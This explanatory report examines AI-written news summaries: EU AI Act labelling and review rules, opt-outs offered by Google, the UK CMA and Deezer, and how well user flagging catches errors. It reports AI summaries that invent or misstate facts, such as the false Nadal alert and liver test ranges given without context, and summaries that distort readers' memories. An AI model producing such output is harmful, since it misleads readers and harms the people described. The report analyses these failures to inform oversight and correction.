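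Placement matters under the law too. According to the guidelines, readers must get the information by the time they first see the text, and a notice fails if they can easily overlook it or have to look for it in a menu or the terms of use. In June 2026, the Commission published a more detailed voluntary code of practice written by independent experts. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *EU AI Act* (2026), a publisher following the code can put the label at the top of the text, near the headline or in the colophon, the section with details about the publication. The colophon is a surprising choice, since few people read it before an article. For very short texts, a notice nearby is enough.

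Reed Smith, another law firm, notes that whether text needs a label depends on when it is published. A newspaper that generated 10,000 archive summaries in July 2026 and published them in September would have had to label or review them all.

### What counts as review

Under the guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and judgment deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that an editor with the authority to approve, change or reject the text uses that authority on substantive grounds. A spelling check, a quick approval, an automated check or the mere existence of an editorial policy does not qualify. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the review.

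The guidelines' section on review does not mention sampling, but the exemption covers text that has undergone review. On the most natural reading, then, checking 400 of 10,000 summaries exempts only those 400. A publisher might argue that its editors control the other 9,600 by monitoring the sample and adjusting the system, but that would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that an editor or reviewer engage with the substance of the text.

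| What happens to an AI summary of a council story | Is a label required? |
|---|---|
| An editor checks it against the article and approves it | No, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
| An editor reads a random sample of the summaries, not including this one | Probably |
| A second AI model checks and approves it | Yes |
| An editor approves it, then AI rewrites it for the app | Yes |
| Journalists can remove it, but nobody reads it before publication | Probably |

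The last case resembles Bloomberg's claim that its journalists had "full control" over its summaries. Under the guidelines, the power to remove a summary would probably not be enough unless someone judged the text to decide whether to remove it.

News organisations whose procedures already allow spot checks may have more room to argue that these are sufficient. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies that sign the code can rely on their existing review procedures and professional standards, "as appropriate". The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

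A site that publishes twenty summaries a day can avoid labelling them if an editor spends 80 minutes checking them, at four minutes each. For a site that publishes 10,000 a day, the same checks would cost $20,000 a day at $30 an hour, while labels would cost almost nothing. The rule therefore gives small publishers a realistic choice and pushes large ones towards labels.

The exemption depends on whether a review took place, not on how many errors it caught. Since reviewers can miss many faults, an unlabelled summary may still be wrong. Readers may also take the missing label as a sign that a person wrote the text, when it may only mean that a person checked it. Some extra trust would be reasonable, because at least someone has compared the facts. Express, a German tabloid, avoids the ambiguity by disclosing both the use of AI and the human check. Simon quotes its notice on AI-assisted articles,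 which says that the editorial team has edited and checked the text and names the editor responsible.

### Text that only one person sees

The guidelines treat text as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, at once or one after another. For example, they exclude a chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can read. By the same reasoning, Article 50(4) would probably not require a label on Apple's notification summaries or on a written digest that a publisher generates for a single subscriber. But a paragraph that the publisher reuses in thousands of digests would probably count as published.

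AI Overviews are harder to classify. Anyone can search for the same thing, but Google may write a new answer each time. An answer that only one searcher sees resembles the chatbot example, but a stored answer that Google shows to everyone would look much more like a publication.

Under Article 50(4), a publisher that shows twenty AI summaries of political news to 100,000 people has to label or review them. If it generates a separate digest for each person instead, it probably has to do neither, even though errors in the digests are much harder to catch.

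Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text must also label the output with a mark that software can detect. For systems already on the market before August, this duty took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Reed Smith. Readers cannot see this mark, so it does not warn them. According to Orrick, the code does not require a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the wording) for texts under 200 tokens, such as a one-line phone summary.

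### How often publishers disclose

American newspapers rarely disclosed their use of AI in the summer of 2025. Russell and colleagues ran 186,507 online articles from 1,528 newspapers through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-written. They then examined 200 of the flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

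The study also reports that 94% of the publishers did not disclose AI use. This figure appears to refer to general policies, not to labels on articles. Of the 200 newspapers, 12 had a public policy that allowed AI and two had one that banned it. The researchers found no public policy for the other 186.

The detector's false alarms can explain little of this. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody used ChatGPT, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, about 187 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be human-written, or roughly two in a sample of 200. A bigger uncertainty is how much the AI contributed. Pangram classed about 43% of the flagged articles as mixed, and its results cannot show whether the AI drafted half of an article or only polished a few paragraphs.

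Because so few articles were labelled, a missing label gave readers almost no information. If the 200 articles were typical, about 8.8% of unlabelled articles contained AI-written text, compared with 9.1% of all articles.

A label could have given readers a good reason to check AI-generated articles, though. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41 of them, compared with five of 100 classed as human-written. The difference suggests that many of these AI articles had received poor review or none.

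The audit does not measure compliance with Article 50(4), because it covers American newspapers a year before the rule took effect. Repeating it in Europe would not be enough either, since an unlabelled AI article is legal if an editor has properly checked it. An auditor would also need the publisher's review records, or at least its staffing figures. Two reviewers can together check about 210 summaries a day at four minutes each. If a site with two reviewers published 1,000 unlabelled AI summaries about public affairs every day, about 790 of them could not have had even a four-minute check.

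## What opt-outs change and for whom

An opt-out can remove AI-written text that a label would leave in front of the reader. Readers can sometimes turn a feature off, and publishers can sometimes stop a company from using their articles, but the person a summary is about usually has neither option. When Apple's software wrongly reported that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, he could turn off the summaries on his own phone but not on anyone else's.

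### How much a reader's switch achieves

An opt-out reduces the number of errors people see only to the extent that they use it:

faulty summaries seen = readers × (1 − share who opt out) × summaries per reader × error rate

Suppose a million people each get ten summaries a day, and 1% of the summaries are faulty. That makes 100,000 faulty summaries a day. If 5% of people turn the feature off, the others still see 95,000. The error rate remains 1%, so everyone who keeps the feature sees as many errors as before. An automated checker that catches 80% of faulty summaries would cut the total to about 20,000, even if nobody opted out.

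The formula assumes that people who opt out would have read as many summaries as everyone else. It also counts what people see, not what they believe. People who distrust AI are probably more likely to opt out, and they were already less likely to believe the errors. If they would have believed 40% of the faulty summaries, and other readers believe 80%, their opting out prevents 2,000 of 78,000 false beliefs a day, a reduction of 2.6% rather than 5%.

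How many people use a switch depends partly on whether it starts on or off. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found that people were considerably more likely to end up with an option if it was the default, although the effect varied a lot between contexts. Keeping the default takes no effort, and some people treat the default as a recommendation.

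The table continues the example, with invented figures for how many people change the setting.

| Arrangement | People who get summaries | Faulty summaries seen a day |
|---|---|---|
| No choice | 100% | 100,000 |
| On by default, and 5% turn them off | 95% | 95,000 |
| Off by default, and 20% turn them on | 20% | 20,000 |

People have the same two options in the last two rows, but they see nearly five times as many errors when summaries are on by default. Turning them off by default withholds about 7.9 million sound summaries a day, some of which people would have found useful. Whether avoiding the errors is worth losing those summaries depends on the kind of app, and Apple now lets people choose by category.

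### Google's missing switch

Google does not let people turn off AI Overviews. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) offered only workarounds in October, and there was still no switch in November, when Tangermann (2026) wrote *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*. CivAI's *How to* suggests installing a browser extension that hides the answers or switching to a search engine that lets users turn AI summaries off. Either takes more effort than changing a setting, so fewer people will probably do it.

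An institution can opt out for many people at once. Los Angeles's school district has used another company's filter to disable AI Overviews for its students, according to *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns* (Bonggolto, 2026). It is the largest district to defy Google's policy on AI in search. Tangermann cites a New York Times report that Google would withdraw its search engine from schools that banned the AI features.

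Google replied that it was giving schools "more choice, not less". It said AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, would guide students through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers. This might make the features better for learning, but a school that wants search without AI still can't get it from Google. The Los Angeles filter works without students having to find a setting, but it also gives students who like AI Overviews no choice.

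### Four measures against AI music at Deezer

The music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days, they make up more than half of all new tracks. Listening to them all, at three minutes each, would take about 640 people a full working day. Deezer instead uses a detection program and bases three other measures on its results (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

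| Measure | What it affects | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Label | What listeners know about a track or album | The listener, by noticing it and deciding what to do |
| Exclusion | Automatic recommendations and Deezer's own playlists | Nobody |
| Filter | Search results | The listener, by turning it on |

Deezer began labeling AI tracks in June 2025. Between January 2025 and August 2026, it removed more than 42 million AI tracks from recommendations. In October 2026, it announced a filter for these tracks and promised to launch it before the end of the year. The tracks stay on the service for people who want them, according to Deezer (2026).

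Recommendations already exclude AI tracks for everyone, so the filter only adds their removal from search for people who turn it on. The extra reduction in listening to AI music is probably tiny. AI tracks account for 1–3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks have a 2% share and 85% of their streams are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music makes up about 0.3% of all streams.

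In a November 2025 survey for Deezer, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out AI music. If all of them used the filter, had listened to as much AI music as everyone else, and had found all of it through search, the filter would remove about 0.14% of streams. The real figure should be lower, because people who object to AI music are unlikely to play much of it, and some who want a filter may not turn it on. The filter mainly gives them some assurance that the music they find was made by people.

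Most newly uploaded tracks probably get few plays, whether a person or an AI made them, so the low share of streams doesn't prove that exclusion works either.

The detector's mistakes also affect all three measures. If it missed 1% of the AI tracks, 900 a day would carry no label, could appear in recommendations and would get past the filter. Listeners would rarely notice, since 97% of people in the survey could not tell AI songs from a real one. A musician whose work the detector wrongly classed as AI would lose both recommendations and some search traffic.

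A news site knows which summaries its own AI wrote, so it doesn't need a detector. It could copy Deezer's exclusion by keeping AI summaries off the home page and showing one only when a reader asks for it, much as Rappler does. But filtering by origin removes good summaries along with faulty ones.

### What the UK requires Google to offer publishers

On 3 June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI search features while still appearing in ordinary results. The CMA can impose such rules because it has found that Google has substantial and entrenched market power in search.

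The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), lets a publisher refuse two uses of its pages by Google. *Grounding* means drawing on a page to write a particular answer, and *training* means using it to adjust the model. Google does not have to remove what a model has already learned. It may not get round a refusal by, for example, paying another company to collect the same pages, but it may still use open-source datasets that happen to contain them.

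Publishers must be able to withhold a whole section of a site or a single page from grounding in search. A newspaper could keep its investigations out of AI Overviews and leave its recipes in. But it can't stay in AI Overviews while leaving AI Mode, because the CMA decided that separate controls for each feature were unnecessary and would add complexity.

Most of the requirement took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the decision. Google has until 3 March 2027 to introduce the page-level control, which it said would take nine months to build.

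Google must not lower a site's ranking, or display it differently in ordinary results, because the site opted out. The requirement covers only what Google shows to people in the UK, so the CMA also barred Google from retaliating elsewhere, such as by ranking the site lower in other countries. Google later made its control available worldwide on 31 August, according to *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

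The CMA's reasons concern bargaining more than accuracy. It wants publishers to make informed decisions, negotiate better deals with Google and keep the traffic that funds their work. It expects readers to benefit from clearer links to sources and, if publishers stay in business, from better material on the web.

An earlier draft would also have required Google to disclose measures of how factual its answers are. The CMA dropped this requirement, partly because competitors would not have had to publish theirs, so nobody could have compared the services. It also had no evidence that Google's answers were less factual than those of similar services. Google must still explain what it does to ensure and measure factuality. A publisher deciding whether to withdraw can therefore expect to learn how often people click through to its site from AI answers, but not how often those answers are wrong.

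### Why publishers have held back

Sites that opt out get no traffic from the AI features, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* that one site opted out as a test and estimated that these features had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google. To make up for that loss, the site's clicks from ordinary results would have to rise by about 27%, because 21 is 27% of the remaining 79. The test found a possible increase in ordinary clicks, but a single site is weak evidence about others.

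Chris Dicker, whose company owns the product review site Trusted Reviews, said in Abu-Fadel's November article that "everyone is holding off." The Economist's head of generative AI said his team had not tested the control either. These remarks come from only a few executives, so they don't show how many publishers are holding off. Better figures should come from the reports Google must send the CMA every six months in the first year, which must include data on how publishers use each control.

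Publishers are opted in unless they act, as Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* points out. But inertia may explain less of the low take-up here than it would among readers changing a phone setting, because publishers had a sensible reason to wait a few weeks. Google had told them how often their content appeared in AI features, but not how many clicks this produced. It had until 3 December to give UK publishers that figure, and a month before the deadline it had nothing to announce, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*.

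Sites that opt out may also lose more than clicks from AI answers. Google has started putting Top Stories, its row of current news articles, inside AI Overviews, and a site that opts out may lose its place there (Southern, 2026, *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*). Google also reportedly threatened to keep publishers out of its pilot AI deals if they opt out (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google*). The ban on lower rankings does not obviously cover such deals, but publishers could argue that the threat defeats the purpose of the requirement, which is partly to stop Google from giving them incentives to take part in its AI features.

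A more basic objection is that a publisher that opts out alone does not get its readers back. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* argues that Google will still show an AI Overview, with links to the publisher's competitors. Search Engine Land gives the example of Expedia, a travel site that Google could replace with another source.

Opting out is a collective-action problem. If every travel site opted out, Google would have much less to base its answers on, but each site does better by staying in while the others decide. A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a stronger position, at least until other sites repeat it. The CMA acknowledged that publishers might feel unable to opt out, and said it would consider further measures on fair payment if needed.

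### Whether summaries would lose their best sources

If reliable publishers withdrew in large numbers, AI answers could get worse for everyone who reads them. Suppose answers are wrong 5% of the time when they rest on reliable sources and 20% of the time when they rest on weak ones. If 80% of answers rest on reliable sources, the overall error rate is 8%. If withdrawals reduced that share to 60%, the error rate would rise to 11%.

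An automated checker that only compares answers with their sources would miss the change, as it would miss Google's premature report of Jake Paul's victory. The risk is probably greatest for local and specialist news. Dozens of outlets cover a presidential speech, but if the only newspaper that covers council meetings opts out, an answer about the Elm Street library may have to rely on a residents' Facebook group.

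The CMA predicts that withdrawals from training will not do much harm to quality, since Google already has a huge index and can pay for content. This is less reassuring about grounding, because older pages are little help with a question about last night's council vote, though Google could pay the newspaper for its report.

If nearly all publishers were still holding off in November, there has been little to measure so far. The page-level control will make a good test possible. A group of newspapers could withhold a random half of their articles for a month while researchers asked Google about the events covered in both halves. They could then compare the accuracy of the answers and see which sources had replaced the withheld articles.

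### Reasons to offer a choice even if the answers are right

There would still be a case for opt-outs if AI Overviews became more accurate, and for publishers it could be stronger. If the summaries were always right, people would have less reason to visit the articles behind them, and the publishers who paid for the reporting would lose more traffic. A reader may prefer a reporter's own words to an accurate summary, and a teacher may want students to find an answer for themselves. The Los Angeles district objected to AI Overviews over privacy as well as accuracy, and fewer errors would not resolve the privacy concern.

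An opt-out is good here if people can find, understand and use it without a penalty, even if few do. By that standard, Google's control for publishers is an improvement with significant gaps, and the lack of a switch for readers is hard to defend.

Some publishers wanted Google to ask permission before using their content, which would have reversed the default. Google objected to separate controls for grounding and training. It said publishers would be free-riding if they accepted grounding, which brings them traffic, but refused the training that makes the product possible. The CMA required neither prior permission nor separate controls.

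### The person in the summary

Being described in a summary does not give a person any of these controls. The duties listed in the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) concern publishers and people who use search. The CMA counts anyone who puts content on the web as a publisher, so an athlete could withhold a personal website from AI Overviews. However, other people's pages about the athlete would still be available, and the opt-out might remove the source most likely to be accurate.

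Other people's opt-outs do little to protect someone who is the subject of a false summary, because it still reaches everyone who keeps the feature. That person may never learn of the summary, particularly if the wording differs from phone to phone, and can't seek any legal remedy until they do.

The company can protect people in this position without waiting for them to act. Its software could, for example, show the original headline whenever an alert concerns a named person's death, arrest, health or sexuality. This rule would have kept the false lines about Mangione, Netanyahu and Nadal off every phone, provided the software identified the original alerts as covering one of those topics.

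## What user flagging catches

A person described in a false summary may never see it, so they often depend on a reader to flag the error. A flag only helps if a reader sees the text, recognises the error and reports it, and the publisher then acts. A report button is easy to add, and Apple was asking users to report unexpected summaries in January 2025.

Let q be the probability that a person who reads a faulty text both recognises the fault and reports it. If k people read the text independently of one another, the chance that none of them reports it is (1 − q)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one flag is

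1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

The table uses three invented values of q.

| People who read the text | q = 0.0001 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With q at 0.001, a faulty summary with 5,000 readers will almost certainly get a flag, and one with a single reader almost certainly won't. On average, 5,000 people send five flags whether they all read the same faulty summary or each hear a different faulty script. With different scripts, though, about 4,995 of them get no flag.

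Flags also arrive late. On average, about 1/q people read a faulty text before the first flag, or 1,000 people in this example. If 500 people an hour read the summary, the first flag arrives after about two hours. If the publisher then takes three hours to remove the summary, another 1,500 people will read it. A flag on a personalised script always comes after its whole audience has heard it.

The formula also assumes that every fault is equally easy to recognise. Suppose q is 0.002 for half of the faults and zero for the other half, which no ordinary reader could recognise. The average is still 0.001, but 5,000 readers would flag only about half of the faulty summaries, and a million readers would flag no more.

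### How often people report

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured how often 372 software developers at Google rated a coding assistant's responses over nine weeks. The developers sent about 36,000 messages and gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to about 200 responses, or 0.6%.

This rate includes approvals and counts ratings as a share of all responses, good and bad, so it does not measure q. A language model classed about 7% of the developers' messages, or some 2,500, as negative in tone. If each of these followed a faulty response, and all 200 ratings were complaints about those responses, the developers used the button for about 8% of the faults they noticed. Some ratings were approvals, so this rough estimate is probably too high.

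Developers also find out quickly when code doesn't work, but a newspaper reader may never learn that a vote count was wrong. If one reader in 40 noticed a fault and 4% of those reported it, q would be 0.001. That makes the figure plausible for news summaries, but it could easily be ten times too high or too low.

The developers expressed displeasure in the conversation about twelve times as often as they rated a response at all. A chatbot company could therefore look for complaints in users' next messages, if its privacy rules allow that. This method doesn't work for phone notifications, because users can't reply to them.

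*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. However, "some of the time" could mean one answer in fifty, and people who find an error can use the better source without telling anyone.

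### How many flags are right

Readers also flag sound text. Suppose they report 0.1% of the faulty summaries they read and 0.01% of the sound ones, perhaps because they dislike the news. If 5% of 100,000 readings are of faulty summaries, the publisher will get about five correct flags and nine or ten mistaken ones. About a third of the flags are correct, but an editor can check them all in an hour at four minutes each. A random sample of 15 summaries, which would take the same hour to check, would probably contain one faulty summary or none.

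Flags help find faults but are a poor measure of the error rate. If the number of flags halves after a model update, the new model may make half as many errors, or its errors may be harder to notice. Checking a random sample can show which happened. Nam and colleagues warn that a user may be annoyed by a correct response or happy with a subtly wrong one.

Many complaints are also specific to one user. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected negative comments from real chatbot conversations and used an AI model to judge which would apply to anyone asking the same question. The model judged that 47.9% would. The rest included personal preferences, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A person who reviewed 165 of the model's decisions agreed with 86% of them.

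### Which faults readers miss

People tend to recognise AI errors by the poor quality of the text. In the survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and more than half of that group named poor content quality as the main sign. A fluent summary with the wrong vote count doesn't have that sign. Another 14% weren't sure whether they had come across any, and one of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

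App reviews also contain few reports of invented content. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites Massenon and colleagues' analysis of three million reviews, in which hallucinations made up 1.75% of the reports of AI errors. The reviews alone don't show whether hallucinations were rare in those apps or users missed most of them.

Omissions and distortions of emphasis are probably even harder for users to catch, since every sentence may be true. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of polarised social media threads led people to think the threads were balanced. A reader would have to read the thread to discover that it was polarised, but *First Impressions* also cites evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow.

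### When a summary changes what the reader remembers

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) found in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* that a misleading summary can distort people's memory of something they saw themselves. Someone who attended a council meeting may therefore miss errors in a summary of it, even though they should be better than most readers at spotting them.

ChatGPT and Gemini were first asked to summarise two short animated videos in which a car hits a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries omitted the most important event, although the videos lasted only 25 seconds and the prompt asked for at least 300 words. Twelve of the 20 also added things that were not in the video, such as extra pedestrians. The test used only two videos, one prompt and two models, one of them the small and dated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so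 these figures are not an error rate for AI summaries in general. Summarising a video is also a different task from shortening a written article.

In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the two videos, which differed mainly in whether the car approached a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a summary and then took a test on what they had seen. Some of the summaries named the wrong sign. The researchers added this error by editing AI-generated summaries, so the experiment did not test the models' own mistakes.

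People who read an accurate summary picked the right sign 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read a misleading one, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). The result was much the same whether the researchers said an AI or a person had written the summary. People who distrusted AI or knew more about it did no better.

The question had two answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. If about half of the participants read a misleading summary, the margin of error on the 44.8% is about eight points, so that group may have done no worse than guessing. Some people may have clearly remembered the wrong sign and others may only have become unsure, but neither would have much reason to press a report button.

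An earlier experiment used written articles, which are closer to news summaries. Participants read an article on a subject such as elections in Thailand, and most then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that small errors inserted into the conversation could give people false memories.

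Sim and colleagues did not ask participants to look for errors or give them a way to report any, so their experiment can't provide a value for q. A road sign is also a small detail. Someone who had watched the crash would probably notice if a summary left out the crash altogether, but the researchers did not test this. Participants could not rewatch the video, whereas a news reader can often open the article.

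A publisher shouldn't rely on people to catch small, plausible errors from memory, even people who were present at the events described. This includes journalists, so a reporter who checks an AI summary of last week's story should have the story open.

### Google's liver test answers

In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving misleading answers about blood tests. According to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026), a search for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" returned figures that did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. A person with liver disease could have compared their results with these figures and wrongly concluded that they were healthy.

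Edwards (2026) reports in *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* that experts contacted by a newspaper called Google's AI Overviews for one health query dangerous. Google then removed the AI Overviews for that query and for a similar one about "liver function tests".

The Guardian tried other wordings, including "lft reference range" (LFT means liver function test), and still got AI Overviews. TechCrunch tried these queries several hours after the story appeared and no longer got any. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the two original queries still had no AI Overview the following Tuesday. But Google still let people put the same questions to AI Mode, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*.

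Google would not discuss individual removals but said it acts when summaries lack context or break its policies, according to International Business Times UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Google blocked a few more phrases, blocked the whole topic of liver tests or changed how the system writes about test results. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) describes the action as limited to specific flagged phrases.

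Blocking those liver queries was a sensible emergency measure, because no answer is better than one that falsely reassures a patient. But it does not stop the system from giving numbers without the conditions that determine what they mean. The same fault could affect answers about kidney tests or children's medicine doses. To find out whether Google had fixed it, a tester would have to ask about other test results whose normal range depends on age or sex.

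Missing information was still a common fault in AI Overviews on health when Agnoli and colleagues published their audit that September.

The flag came from Guardian journalists who had looked for errors and asked experts about them. The experts could recognise the fault immediately, and the newspaper could make sure that Google heard about it. People who search for the normal range of a liver test usually don't know it, so few can recognise a misleading answer. Suppose one searcher in 500 is a clinician who would notice the problem, and one in 20 of those would report it. Then q, the chance that a given searcher reports the problem, is 0.0001, and about 10,000 people would see the answer before the first flag.

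A publisher can arrange similar help without waiting for a newspaper investigation. It could pay a few liver specialists to try questions in their field and put them in direct contact with someone who can withdraw answers. Their flags would be far more useful than the same number from random users, though they would cover only the subjects the publisher thought to include.

### Making flags more useful

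Readers can recognise more faults if they can see the source, as participants did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. Since many readers won't follow a link, a site could let them tap a claim to see the sentence from the source article that supports it. If the software found no supporting sentence, readers would know the claim might be ungrounded and could report it without knowing the right answer.

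The form of a flag also affects how useful it is. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites research showing that ratings and short comments are sparse and noisy, and mostly amount to approval or rejection. If a reader gives a ten-sentence summary a thumbs down, the editor still has to find the faulty sentence. If the reader can select the sentence and type a few words, such as "the vote was 8–3", the editor may need only seconds. Typing takes effort, so the site should still accept a flag without a comment. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people responded more favourably to messages that told them to check results and give feedback than to general warnings about mistakes. Those preferences may not predict which message gets more people to flag errors, but a site could easily test both wordings.

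Comments can help a model fix its errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in 2,000 answers to difficult questions and asked two models to improve them. The larger model fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with simulated user feedback. The smaller model fixed 43% and 78%. In real conversations, users' own comments raised the rate from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. The figures for real conversations are less reliable because an AI judge decided whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and its judgments on those conversations agreed only weakly with human ones.

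A publisher also has to confirm that the fix worked, and a general quality check can be misleading. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases from real conversations in which only the revision made with user feedback had solved the problem. A strong AI judge comparing the two revisions preferred the one that solved the problem in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. In the rest, it preferred the other revision or called a tie. A company that relied on the judge to accept changes could reject corrections its users had asked for.

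It is safer to turn each confirmed flag into a test for that fault. In the liver case, the publisher would ask the model for the normal range and fail any answer that did not mention how it depends on the person. The test should include different wordings and related questions about other organs, because a company could pass a test with one fixed question by blocking it. The publisher would then run all its tests before releasing a new model or changing the instructions.

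Each test also needs several runs to catch intermittent faults. If a fault appears in one answer out of six, it takes 17 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Every confirmed flag would add to the tests, but they would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had noticed, so the publisher would still need random samples to find the others.

The most useful figures a company could publish about user flags would be how many it received, how many it confirmed, and how long it took to act. These would let outsiders judge how well it responds. The number of flags alone would be a bad basis for comparing companies, because a high count could mean either poor summaries or a flag button that is easy to find.

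Showing a live count of flags beside each summary is riskier. *First Impressions* cites an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which people conformed more to the majority view when they could see what percentage of commenters agreed. A flag count might have a similar effect, so a few mistaken flags could attract more, and a group that disliked an accurate summary could make it look doubtful. The site could avoid this by showing a notice only after an editor had confirmed the fault. If the reported fault could cause serious harm, the site could hide the summary until an editor had checked it.

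Even a quick fix doesn't reach people who have already read the text. In the example at the start of this section, about 2,500 people had seen the faulty summary before the publisher removed it. A site with registered readers could send a correction to everyone who opened the summary. The notice should state the correct fact, since readers who are told only that "an earlier summary contained an error" have nothing to replace the false detail with.

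A publisher that keeps its personalised texts can also use one flag to correct an error across all of them. Suppose a model misreads the council story and puts the wrong vote count into 5,000 listeners' scripts, each worded differently. If each listener has a 0.1% chance of reporting the error (q = 0.001), there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will, the same as for a shared summary with 5,000 readers. The publisher can then search the other scripts for the claim and correct it in the next programme for everyone who heard it. If it doesn't keep the scripts, or treats each flag as a complaint about one person's text, a report will lead to a correction for only one of the 5,000 listeners.
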